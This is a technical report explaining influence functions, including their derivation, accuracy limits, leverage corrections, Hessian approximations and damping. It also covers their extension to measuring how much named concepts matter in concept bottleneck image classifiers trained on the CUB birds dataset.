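# Influence Functions as a Measure of Concept Importance in Neural Network Classifiers

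## What a learned concept is and what it means for one to matter

An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a fitted model would change if one of its training examples counted for slightly more or less. The method comes from the study of linear regression, and machine-learning researchers later adapted it to find the training data behind a model's predictions (Zhang, Han et al., 2025, *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*). In *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hu, Ren and colleagues (2024) applied the method to concepts, meaning properties that a person can name, such as "striped". They used it to estimate how a classifier's decisions would change if it had never learned a given concept.

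Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "zebra" and someone asks how much the concept "striped" contributed. The example comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which found that the striped concept mattered to the zebra class in a widely used image network. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on GoogLeNet, a classifier from the mid-2010s, and got the same result. It is harder to say how much the concept matters, because the answer depends on what one imagines removing: the stripes from this photograph, the concept from the classifier as a whole, or the striped photographs from the training data.

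### The numbers inside a classifier

A neural network classifier uses a series of layers to turn an image's pixel values into a list of numbers, one per class. A typical layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by weights, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. The intermediate numbers for a given image are the network's activations, and the numbers at the end are the class scores, or logits. A last step converts these scores into probabilities, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

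During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights, also called its parameters, in small steps to lower the training loss. This loss is a number that increases as the predictions on the training examples get further from the correct labels. After training, the parameters stay the same for every image, while the activations differ from one image to the next. Some ways of measuring a concept's importance change the activations, and others change the parameters.

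Researchers look for concepts in the activations rather than in single pixels, because no pixel means "striped". Raw activations are not readable either, since none of them is labeled, and there are a great many. Schmalwasser and colleagues count 100,352 numbers per image in the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a standard image network, and 1,049,600 in the last layer of the more recent EVA-02-L/14.

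"Concept" has no settled definition. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, cite one under which concepts are features "important for the model's decision-making process". That definition is awkward for measuring importance because it rules out unimportant concepts. Under the looser definition that they find most common, a concept is a notion that natural language can describe. In this report, a concept is a property that a person can name and that the network represents, either as one unit or as a direction in its activations, whether or not it matters to any decision.

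### Concepts as named units

One way to get readable activations is to train the network to produce them. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) resized one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per named concept, and added a term to the training loss that penalises the difference between each unit's activation and a human annotation of its concept. In the resulting classifier, a concept predictor $g$ maps the image $x$ to a list of concept values $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and a label predictor $f$ maps that list to the class scores, so the whole model is $f(g(x))$. The concept layer is called a "bottleneck" because the label predictor receives no other information about the image.

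The label predictor is usually linear. The score for class $k$ is then

$$s_k(x) = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\,\hat{c}_j,$$

where $w_{kj}$ is the weight that connects concept $j$ to class $k$ and $b_k$ is a constant. If the weight from "striped" to "zebra" is positive, a higher value for "striped" raises the zebra score.

Koh and colleagues compared several training schemes. In the independent scheme, the label predictor learns from the human concept annotations. In the sequential scheme, it learns from the outputs of an already trained concept predictor. The joint scheme trains both stages at once on a weighted sum of their losses, so the concept units can deviate from the annotations if that helps predict the class.

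Koh and colleagues tested classification mainly on the Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 dataset (CUB), which is still the standard one for these models. It has 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species. For each photograph, a single crowdworker, not a birding expert, marked 312 attributes as present or absent and recorded how certain each judgement was. Because these labels are noisy, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If annotators marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, for example, every crow would be labelled as having black wings. They then kept only the attributes present in at least 10 species, which left 112.

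These 112 yes-or-no concepts are answers to multiple-choice questions about properties such as wing colour and beak length. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) counts 28 such questions. In the example from *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), "wing color" becomes one concept for red wings, another for brown wings, and so on. "Striped" is also in CUB, as an option for the pattern of a bird's back.

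On this task the jointly trained bottleneck misclassified 19.9% of the test photographs, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network with the same architecture. The independent and sequential versions both misclassified about 24%. The bottleneck therefore reduces accuracy on CUB, but not by much when the two stages are trained together.

The majority vote gives all photographs of a species the same concept labels, even for parts of the bird that are not visible in a given photograph. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that these species-level labels match the original per-photograph labels on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. The best classifier they trained on the per-photograph labels alone named the right species 37.5% of the time, while the accuracy reported for bottleneck models is commonly above 70%.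 Noise in the annotations may account for part of the gap, but the concept units probably also carry information about the species that their names do not suggest.

### Concepts as directions

Most networks have no bottleneck layer, and their training data has no concept labels. To find "striped" in such a network, Kim and colleagues collect photographs of striped things (sets of about 30 images were enough for some of their experiments) and a second set of random photographs, run both through the network, and record the activations at one layer. They then train a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups of activations apart. The probe's boundary is a flat surface in the space of activations, and the concept direction is the vector perpendicular to that surface, pointing towards the striped side. If $a(x)$ is the vector of activations for a new image $x$ and $v$ is the concept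 direction, then $v \cdot a(x)$ measures how far the image lies along that direction.

Schmalwasser and colleagues use a method that needs less computation. They average the activations of the concept images and subtract the average over all images, concept and random. Across eight networks, several of them recent, the resulting directions separated concept images from random ones with average accuracies between 83% and 97%. When no probe can separate the two sets, researchers usually take this to mean that the network has not learned the concept, at least not at that layer or in linear form.

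One reason to look for directions rather than single units, which would be simpler, is that individual units often respond to several unrelated things. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) describes this as "polysemanticity". A network may also need to represent more features than it has units. According to work on superposition, the starting point for *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), networks do this by encoding features as directions that span many units.

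Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder can find concepts that the analyst did not specify in advance. It is a smaller model trained on the classifier's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a longer list of numbers $z_1, z_2, \dots$, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, $\hat{a} = \sum_i z_i d_i$ (some versions add a constant). Because only a few terms are active for any image, each direction $d_i$ has a reasonable chance of representing a single concept. According to *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), researchers have used the method on vision models to recover object parts, textures and attributes. A person still has to name each direction by looking at the images that activate it.

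Directions are easier to obtain than bottleneck units, but they are weaker evidence. When Koh and colleagues probed an ordinary network for the CUB concepts, the probes got 9% of the concept labels wrong, compared with 3% for the units of a bottleneck model. More fundamentally, a probe shows that information is present in the activations, which does not prove that the rest of the network uses it. Similarly, the aircraft study found that a sparse autoencoder direction whose top images all look alike to a person may still have no effect on the classifier's output.

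### Three ways to take a concept away

One can test whether a concept has an effect by removing it and seeing what changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing explanation methods, including several of the most widely used, work this way. They differ mainly in how they remove features, which model output they measure and how they summarise the result. The paper analyses input features, but its analysis also applies to concepts if we treat the concept values as inputs to the rest of the model.

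An analyst can switch a concept off in the trained model by changing the value of "striped" for one photograph, keeping every parameter fixed, and recomputing the zebra score. The drop in the zebra score is a fixed-model score for the concept. In a bottleneck model with a linear label predictor, setting $\hat{c}_{\text{striped}}$ to zero lowers the zebra score by the weight on "striped" times its old value. If the concept is a direction $v$, the analyst can subtract the component of the activations along $v$.

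Even here, "off" needs a definition. Covert and colleagues list zero, a chosen default value, and averages over several kinds of replacement, which can give different results. In Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint CUB models, the units hold logits, and a logit of zero means a 50% probability that the concept is present. Koh and colleagues therefore marked a concept as absent by setting its unit to the 5th percentile of its values in the training data. They also changed all the options for a property together, because a bird whose back is not striped must have some other back pattern.

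**Leaving the concept out and refitting the model.** The analyst deletes "striped" from the list of concepts, keeps all the photographs, and retrains the model. The refitted score is the original model's zebra score minus the refitted model's, so a positive value means the concept supports the class. Covert and colleagues place leave-one-covariate-out, which trains a separate model without a given input feature, in this category. Hu and colleagues refit both stages of the bottleneck model because the concept predictor also learned from the "striped" labels.

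When a model is refitted without a concept, other concepts can make up for its absence. The CUB concepts, for example, come from multiple-choice questions. If every bird had exactly one back pattern, then "not solid, not spotted, not multi-coloured" would imply "striped". A linear label predictor without the striped concept could then reproduce the original model's outputs exactly by shifting its constant and its other weights, so the refitted score could be zero even if the fixed-model score was large. This holds only roughly in the real dataset, because the majority vote and the filter for rare attributes break up the sets of options. The fixed-model score measures how much this model uses the concept, while the refitted score measures how much a model trained on the same photographs needs it.

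**Removing the training examples that carry the concept.** The analyst can also delete the striped photographs and retrain. For a single example, this is leave-one-out retraining, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the starting point for many methods of attributing predictions to data. For a whole concept, the result depends heavily on which examples count as carrying it. Deleting every striped animal from a set of wildlife photographs would leave hardly any zebras, so the zebra score would drop sharply for reasons that have little to do with stripes. With the species-level labels in CUB, a species has a striped back in all its photographs or in none, so removing the concept's examples removes whole species. A more informative experiment might delete only the striped examples of other classes, to test whether they helped the network learn the concept it later used for zebras.

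Switching a concept off takes one pass through the trained model and needs no approximation. Refitting takes a full training run for every concept, and leave-one-out takes one for every photograph. Influence functions estimate the results of both without retraining, and Hu and colleagues derive a version for each. Influence functions can also estimate effects on outputs other than class scores. *Concept Influence* (2026) calculates how much each training example contributes to a model's activation along a concept direction.

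All of these measurements describe the model. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which does not cause arthritis. A model that predicts arthritis may still rely heavily on swelling because the two occur together. If it does, swelling would correctly have a high importance score.

### One photograph, one class or a whole test set

Kim and colleagues' score covers a whole class, not just the one photograph in the zebra question. It is the share of zebra photographs for which a small push along the striped direction raises the zebra score. It counts only the sign of each change, so a share of 90% could reflect large effects or tiny ones. Other measures are based on the loss or accuracy over the whole test set. Hu and colleagues, for instance, remove concepts from a CUB model and record the change in its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses.

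The answers at these levels can disagree. A concept may raise a class score in some photographs and lower it in others, and a signed average will then hide both effects. Refitting moves all the weights, so it can change the score of a photograph that contains no stripes. Setting "striped" to zero would not change that score, because the concept's value is already zero. CUB has about 59 photographs per species on average, so if only one species depended on a concept, losing it would lower overall accuracy by at most about half a percentage point, even if the classifier then got every photograph of that species wrong.

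## How influence functions estimate the removal of a training example

A training example's leave-one-out effect is the change in a prediction when the model is retrained without that example. An influence function estimates this effect using only the trained model. It calculates how fast the fitted parameters change as the example's weight starts to change, then extrapolates linearly to a weight of zero.

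### From robust statistics to neural networks

*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) traces the idea back to an expansion that Richard von Mises published in the 1940s. The name comes from robust statistics, the study of how much a few unusual data points can distort an estimate. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) treated an estimator (a rule such as "take the mean") as a function of the data and studied what is essentially its first derivative.

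Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, wanted to find the observations that most affect a regression's coefficients. Refitting the regression without each observation in turn took a lot of computation, and he showed that the effect of each deletion can be calculated from a single fit to the full data. A badly fitted observation is not necessarily an influential one. In one of his examples, a set of US economic data for 1947 to 1962, deleting 1951 changed the coefficients most, although the model's largest standardised error was for 1956.

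For decades, researchers used influence functions on small datasets. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, mention a 1980 study with 24 observations and 10 parameters. They applied the same formula to image classifiers, including a small convolutional network, and found ways to compute it without storing or inverting a huge matrix.

### The derivation

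Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the training examples, each an input with its label, and let $\ell(z, \theta)$ be the loss on example $z$ when the model's parameters are $\theta$. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i, \theta).$$

Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$. The fitted parameters become

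$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(z, \theta).$$

At a minimum the gradient, the vector of first derivatives, is zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

This holds for every small $\varepsilon$, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to $\varepsilon$ is zero as well:

$$\left[\nabla^2 R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\nabla^2 \ell(z, \hat\theta_\varepsilon)\right]\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

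At $\varepsilon = 0$ the second term in the bracket vanishes. What remains there is the Hessian $H = \nabla^2 R(\hat\theta)$, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the training loss curves around the fitted parameters. Solving for the derivative gives

$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta).$$

Every example has weight $1/n$ in the average loss, so setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$ removes $z$ completely. Multiplying the rate by this change in weight gives the estimated shift in the parameters:

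$$\hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta \approx \frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta).$$

One more use of the chain rule turns this into an effect on a single prediction. If $s(\theta)$ is the zebra score of one test photograph, then

$$s(\hat\theta_{-z}) - s(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla s(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta).$$

A negative value means the zebra score would fall without $z$, so $z$ supports the class. The meaning of the sign differs between papers. Koh and Liang's main formula, $-\nabla \ell(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta)$, gives the change in the loss on a test example, rather than in a class score, when $z$ is given more weight rather than removed.

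The factor $\nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta)$ is large when the model fits $z$ badly, so mislabelled and ambiguous examples tend to have a lot of influence. The factor $H^{-1}$ accounts for the rest of the training data. The parameters move little in directions where the loss curves steeply, because a small shift there would make predictions on the other examples much worse, but they can move a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

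Koh and Liang showed why $H^{-1}$ matters using a logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities) trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left $H^{-1}$ out, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7. This happened only because pixel values are never negative, which makes any two images look somewhat alike. With $H^{-1}$ included, many of the training 7s turned out to be harmful.

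### The mean of four numbers

A simple example is the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10. It is the value of $\theta$ that minimises the average of the losses $\tfrac{1}{2}(x_i - \theta)^2$, so it counts as a fitted model with one parameter, $\hat\theta = 4$.

The gradient of the loss on 10 is $-(10 - 4) = -6$ and the Hessian is 1. The formula therefore estimates that removing 10 changes the mean by $\tfrac{1}{4} \times 1 \times (-6) = -1.5$, from 4 to 2.5. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is actually 2, a change of $-2$, so the estimated change is in the right direction but only three quarters of the right size.

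In this case the whole path is easy to write down. With extra weight $\varepsilon$ on 10, the fitted value is

$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon = \frac{4 + 10\varepsilon}{1 + \varepsilon}, \qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = \frac{6}{(1+\varepsilon)^2}.$$

The slope is 6 at the start and grows to about 10.7 by the time $\varepsilon$ reaches $-1/4$. As the other three numbers make up a larger share of the total weight, each further reduction in $\varepsilon$ moves the mean more. The influence function uses the initial slope throughout, so it underestimates how far the mean moves.

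Estimating a loss instead of the parameter adds another error. For a test value of 5, the loss at $\hat\theta = 4$ is 0.5. After the removal, the true loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(5-2)^2 = 4.5$, an increase of 4. The influence formula multiplies the slope of the test loss, $-1$, by the estimated shift, $-1.5$, and predicts an increase of 1.5. Much of the gap arises because the formula approximates the curved test loss with a straight line. The class scores of a linear label predictor do not have this problem, since they are linear in its weights.

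### What the formula assumes

The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum, where the gradient is zero. If training stopped early, retraining without the example $z$ would combine the effect of removing $z$ with the parameters' remaining movement toward the minimum.

**The Hessian must be invertible.** It has no inverse if the parameters can move in some direction without changing the loss. This happens easily in classifiers. For example, adding the same amount to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Concepts that determine one another, like a complete set of back patterns, also create such flat directions. A penalty on large weights removes them because it makes one of the equivalent solutions better than the others.

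The influence formula assumes a smooth loss, one with a second derivative. Koh and Liang tried the formula on a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss consists of two straight pieces joined at a corner. It greatly overestimated the effects of removal. The second derivative is zero along a straight piece, so it doesn't show how near the corner is. When they rounded off the corner slightly for the influence calculation, the estimates closely matched the results of retraining.

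Influence functions assume that removing training examples changes the model only slightly. This is usually true for one example out of thousands, but it may not be for a large group, or even for a single example if the model depends heavily on it.

Neural networks usually violate several of these assumptions at once. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that a network's loss surface is often flat in some directions and curves downwards in others, and that people rarely train networks until the loss stops falling. The derivation therefore suggests a quantity worth computing for a neural network but does not guarantee that it matches the leave-one-out effect. It gives a stronger guarantee for the label predictor of a concept bottleneck model if the predictor is linear and trained separately to convergence with a small penalty on its weights.

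### Leverage and unusual inputs

In linear regression the error has an exact form. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the inputs $x_i$, and let $e_i$ be the residual of example $i$, its true value minus its fitted value. For the squared loss $\tfrac{1}{2}e_i^2$, the gradient is $-e_i x_i$ and the Hessian is $X^\top X / n$, so the influence estimate of the change in the coefficients is $-(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i e_i$. The actual change is

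$$\hat\theta_{-i} - \hat\theta = -\frac{(X^\top X)^{-1} x_i\, e_i}{1 - h_i}, \qquad h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i.$$

In least-squares linear regression, the exact change in the parameters after removing example $i$ equals the influence estimate divided by $1 - h_i$. Here $h_i$ is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the fitted value at $x_i$ depends on the example's own label. The formula follows from an identity that Cook used to update $(X^\top X)^{-1}$ after deleting one row of $X$.

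Leverage depends only on the inputs. For a straight line fitted to one input variable, it is $1/n$ plus a term that grows with the input's squared distance from the mean, according to Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *Outliers and Influential Points* (2015). If the inputs are now 1, 2, 3 and 10, their leverages are as follows.

| Input | Leverage $h$ | Influence estimate as a share of the true change, $1 - h$ |
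|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 57% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.27 | 73% |
| 10 | 0.97 | 3% |

Suppose the labels for these inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first three points lie exactly on a line with slope 1, but the fourth pulls the fitted slope down to 0.28. Removing the fourth point would raise the slope by 0.72, but the influence estimate of the increase is only about 0.02. The estimate is too small because the isolated fourth point has pulled the line so close to itself that its residual is only $-0.18$, which makes its gradient small.

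The estimate's proportional error is largest for examples with unusual inputs, which are often the ones an analyst most wants to check. An unusual label alone does not have this effect. A mean is a regression with a constant and no other inputs, so every example has leverage $1/n$. In the earlier example with four numbers, the leverage was $1/4$, so the estimate would have been three quarters of the true change whichever number was removed.

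The leverages in a regression add up to the number of coefficients, so the average leverage is the number of coefficients divided by $n$. A least-squares label predictor with CUB's 112 concepts and a constant, fitted to 6,000 photographs, would have an average leverage of about 0.02, so the influence estimate for a typical photograph would be only about 2% too small. As the number of coefficients approaches the number of examples, the average leverage approaches 1 and the plain formula becomes useless unless a penalty shrinks the coefficients.

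### Newton steps and rescaled influence

The correction for leverage is a special case of the Newton step. A Newton step replaces a loss with a quadratic approximation and jumps to the minimum of that approximation. To estimate the removal of example $i$, one takes a Newton step on the loss of the examples that remain, starting from $\hat\theta$:

$$\hat\theta_{-i} \approx \hat\theta + \Big(\sum_{j \neq i}\nabla^2 \ell(z_j, \hat\theta)\Big)^{-1}\nabla \ell(z_i, \hat\theta).$$

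The Newton step differs from the influence formula only in its Hessian. The influence formula uses the curvature of the old loss, which still includes example $i$, while the Newton step uses the curvature of the new loss. In the example of the mean, the influence function divides the gradient of $-6$ by 4, the number of values before the removal. The Newton step divides it by 3, which gives the correct change of $-2$. A Newton step is exact whenever the loss is quadratic, as it is in linear regression. Koh and Liang describe their formula as a single Newton step, meaning a step for an infinitesimal change in weight, for which the two Hessians are the same.

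Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, note that Daryl Pregibon found in 1981 that the Newton step was remarkably accurate for logistic regression. The Newton step's theoretical advantage over the plain formula remained hard to quantify. Earlier proofs required the loss to curve upwards by some minimum amount at every value of the parameters. Logistic regression does not meet this condition, because its curvature approaches zero as the weights grow. In their later paper, Rubinstein and Hopkins needed such a condition only near the point where the Newton step ends.

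They then worked out the errors for logistic regression with $d$ normally distributed features and far more than $d^2$ examples. When one random example is removed, the Newton step has an error of order $d/n^2$ and differs from the influence estimate by order $d^{3/2}/n^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 features, the influence function's error should therefore be roughly ten times the Newton step's. The removal shifts the parameters by order $\sqrt{d}/n$, so the influence function's error is about $d/n$ relative to that shift, which matches the average leverage in linear regression. For a loss with several minima, such as a neural network's, the theorem guarantees only that some minimum of the new loss lies near the end of the Newton step, and retraining from scratch could end at a different one.

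The disadvantage of the Newton step is its cost, since each removal needs a new inverse Hessian. The influence function needs one inverse for all removals, and its estimates add up: the estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. Rubinstein and Hopkins proposed a compromise. Their rescaled influence function takes the Newton step for each example separately and adds the results. For logistic regression this means dividing each ordinary influence estimate by $1 - h_i$, with

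$$h_i = \hat y_i(1-\hat y_i)\; x_i^\top H_{\text{sum}}^{-1}\, x_i,$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the predicted probability and $H_{\text{sum}}$ is the Hessian of the summed loss. The factor $\hat y_i(1 - \hat y_i)$ is 0.25 for a prediction of 50% and about 0.01 for a prediction of 99%, so an unusual input has much less leverage if the classifier is already sure of it.

On image, text and audio classification tasks, the rescaled estimates were usually close to the results of refitting, while the plain ones were usually too small. The plain estimates still often ranked the removals correctly. Rubinstein and Hopkins attribute this to the correction factor. If all examples have similar leverage, the plain estimates are all too small by about the same proportion, which preserves their order. When leverage varies a lot, the ranking can also be wrong, as it was on a task of telling cats from dogs.

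In the example of the mean, the rescaled estimate is exact when one number is removed but not when two are. Removing both 3 and 10 lowers the mean to 1.5, while the rescaled estimate is 2.33 and the plain estimate is 2.75. The rescaled estimate is wrong because the correction for each number accounts for the loss of that number from the Hessian but not for the loss of the other.

### Altering an example instead of deleting it

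Koh and Liang also derived an estimate for what would happen if a training example had been different. Replacing $z$ with an altered version $z'$ amounts to taking a weight of $1/n$ from $z$ and giving it to $z'$, so the two effects combine:

$$\hat\theta_{z \to z'} - \hat\theta \approx -\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\left[\nabla \ell(z', \hat\theta) - \nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta)\right].$$

The alteration need not be small. It can be a different word in a sentence or a different label, because only the weight shifts gradually from one version to the other. If the input changes only slightly, by $\delta$, the difference in brackets is approximately $[\nabla_x \nabla_\theta \ell(z, \hat\theta)]\,\delta$, and one can calculate which change to the input would affect a given prediction most.

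Suppose the 10 in the list of four numbers should have been a 3. The gradients are 1 for the new value and $-6$ for the old one, so the estimated change in the mean is $-\tfrac{1}{4} \times 7 = -1.75$, which gives the correct new mean of 2.25. The estimate is exact because the list still has four numbers, so the Hessian doesn't change as it does in deletion, where that change is the main source of error. The estimate is also exact in linear regression when only a label changes, but if the input changes, $X^\top X$ changes too and the estimate is approximate.

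Koh and Liang used the version of influence functions that estimates the effect of a small change to a training example to attack a classifier through its training data. They took Inception v3, an image network from the mid-2010s, froze all but its last layer and trained that layer on 1,800 pictures to tell dogs from fish. For each of 591 correctly classified test pictures, they looked for a change too small for a person to see that, when made to a single training picture, would reverse the prediction after retraining. They succeeded for 335 of the 591.

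### Computing with a Hessian too large to store

A linear label predictor for CUB has 200 classes with 113 weights each, or 22,600 parameters. Its Hessian has about 510 million entries, which take up roughly 2 gigabytes, so a computer can invert it directly. A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. The computation needed to invert a Hessian grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

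However, the influence formula uses $H^{-1}$ only in a product with a vector, so the full inverse is unnecessary. Koh and Liang compute $u = H^{-1}\nabla s(\hat\theta)$ once for a test photograph. The estimate for any training example is then the dot product of $u$ with that example's gradient, divided by $n$. Multiplying a vector $v$ by $H$ also takes little computation, because $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$. For one example, this takes about as much computation as a gradient and doesn't require storing $H$.

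Conjugate gradients is a standard algorithm that uses Hessian-vector products to find $H^{-1}v$. It searches for the vector $t$ that minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}t^\top H t - v^\top t$. The gradient of this expression, $Ht - v$, is zero exactly when $t = H^{-1}v$. The search takes as many steps as there are parameters to reach the exact answer, but far fewer usually give a good approximation. Each step goes through the whole training set.

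LiSSA, a method from research on optimisation that Koh and Liang adapted, avoids those full passes. It rests on the series

$$H^{-1}v = v + (I-H)v + (I-H)^2v + \cdots,$$

which converges if the curvature in every direction is above 0 and no greater than 1. Scaling down the loss can ensure the upper limit. If $H$ were the single number 0.5 and $v$ were 1, the running total would be 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards the correct answer of 2. The program computes each total from the one before, $t_j = v + (I - H)t_{j-1}$, and at each step it replaces $H$ with the Hessian of one randomly chosen training example. On 55,000 images of digits, Koh and Liang got accurate estimates by averaging ten runs of 5,000 steps.

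The series converges slowly in flat directions. In a direction with curvature 0.0001, 5,000 steps reach only about 39% of the correct value. Random sampling also makes the result vary from run to run. Koh, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling*, tried to reduce this variation by choosing more representative examples. One of their methods draws a fixed number of examples for each class, favouring those that the model considers likely to belong to that class. They tested it by using influence functions to make an image network forget one of its ten classes. With 900 samples, the method performed as well as random sampling with 1,300 and took 17% less time. The advantage shrank as the number of samples grew. The test measured how well the network forgot a whole class, so it is only indirect evidence about estimates for single examples.

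K-FAC and its refinement EK-FAC approximate the curvature matrix itself. They ignore interactions between layers. Within each layer, they replace the large matrix with a Kronecker product of two small ones, in which every entry of one matrix multiplies the whole of the other. One small matrix describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and so a trillion curvature values, but the two factors contain only two million numbers in total. Inverting the product requires inverting only the factors. EK-FAC keeps the directions that the factors define and remeasures the curvature along each one, which takes another pass through the training data. Sindlinger and colleagues describe this family as the most faithful in theory of the approximations they compared. In their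 experiments on small language models, though, the extra pass did not clearly improve the results, and they used plain K-FAC.

All these shortcuts add error to a formula that is already approximate. In *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models*, Sun and Valaee (2026) avoid this added error by rewriting the problem so that its size depends on the training data instead of the model. They express every possible shift of the parameters as a combination of the gradients of the model's outputs on the training examples, then solve for the coefficients, one for each output of each example. A model with one output and 1,000 training examples therefore needs at most 1,000 coefficients, however many parameters it has, and the system to solve gets smaller as more examples are removed. Their method also uses the curvature of the loss on the remaining data, so the result is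 a Newton step.

The method works only for models that stay close to a linear approximation of themselves throughout training. It also loses its advantage when there are many classes. With 200 bird species and 6,000 photographs, the method would have 1.2 million coefficients, more than fifty times the number of parameters in the linear label predictor.

### Damping

When the Hessian has flat or downward-curving directions, the usual remedy is damping, which replaces $H$ with $H + \lambda I$ for a small positive $\lambda$. Koh and Liang set $\lambda$ to 0.01 for a convolutional network that they had stopped training before it converged. In a direction with curvature $\mu$, the inverse then multiplies the gradient by $1/(\mu + \lambda)$ instead of $1/\mu$. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the multiplier for a direction with curvature 1 drops only from 1 to 0.99, but for a nearly flat direction with curvature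 0.0001 it drops from 10,000 to 99. For a direction with curvature $-0.005$, it changes from $-200$ to $200$, so the estimate no longer moves the parameters the wrong way. A direction that curves downwards more steeply than $-0.01$ would need a larger $\lambda$.

Damping is equivalent to adding a penalty on movement away from $\hat\theta$, so the estimate describes a model retrained under that penalty. If $\lambda$ is very large, the penalty outweighs the curvature and the formula reduces to comparing the gradients of the training and test examples directly, without $H^{-1}$. Even a moderate value changes what the formula estimates. Citing 2022 work by Juhan Bae and others, Koh, Lyu and colleagues write that influence functions on deep networks match the leave-one-out effect less well than they match the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's predictions on the remaining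 data close to what they were.

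## How the estimate is extended from examples to concepts

Influence functions estimate the effect of a training example by reducing its weight in the training loss to zero. A concept is harder to remove this way because it contributes to the loss on every example and because removing it also removes parameters from the model.

The training loss of a concept predictor is the sum of a grid of errors, with a row for each photograph and a column for each concept. CUB has 112 concepts and 6,000 training photographs, so deleting a photograph removes a row of 112 errors, and deleting a concept removes a column of 6,000. Correcting one wrong annotation changes a single cell. Hu and colleagues derive an estimate for each of these edits. An estimate that extrapolates from a small change is likely to be less accurate for deleting a concept, which removes 1/112 of the grid, than for deleting a photograph,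 which removes 1/6,000.

The change in size is a separate problem because the influence formula estimates the difference between the old parameters and the retrained ones. The last layer of the concept predictor has a row of weights for each concept, and the linear label predictor has a weight from each concept to each class. A model retrained without "striped" lacks the row and weights for that concept, so the difference is undefined.

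Hu and colleagues assume sequential training, in which the label predictor learns from the concept predictor's outputs. Removing a concept changes those outputs, so they edit the concept predictor first and then use its new outputs to edit the label predictor. Their theorems do not cover joint training, which gave the most accurate concept bottleneck model on CUB.

### Updating the concept predictor

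The retrained concept predictor has 111 outputs, one fewer than the original, so Hu and colleagues pad it with a row of zeros in its last layer, where the row for "striped" used to be. The padded network has 112 outputs. It predicts the other 111 concepts exactly as the retrained network does and always gives zero for "striped". An estimate of the padded network therefore becomes an estimate of the retrained one once the zeros are deleted. The padding does not restrict the other parameters, because the errors on the remaining concepts do not depend on the row for "striped".

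Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the concept predictor and $L_j(\theta)$ its total error on concept $j$ over all photographs. The original parameters $\hat\theta$ minimise the sum of all the $L_j$. After the removal of concept $r$, the retrained parameters $\hat\theta_{-r}$ minimise

$$L_{-r}(\theta) = \sum_{j \neq r} L_j(\theta),$$

so the gradient of $L_{-r}$ is zero there. A linear approximation of this gradient, starting from the original parameters, gives

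$$0 \approx \nabla L_{-r}(\hat\theta) + \nabla^2 L_{-r}(\hat\theta)\,(\hat\theta_{-r} - \hat\theta).$$

Solving for the new parameters gives Hu and colleagues' Theorem 4.4:

$$\hat\theta_{-r} \approx \hat\theta - \left[\nabla^2 L_{-r}(\hat\theta)\right]^{-1}\nabla L_{-r}(\hat\theta).$$

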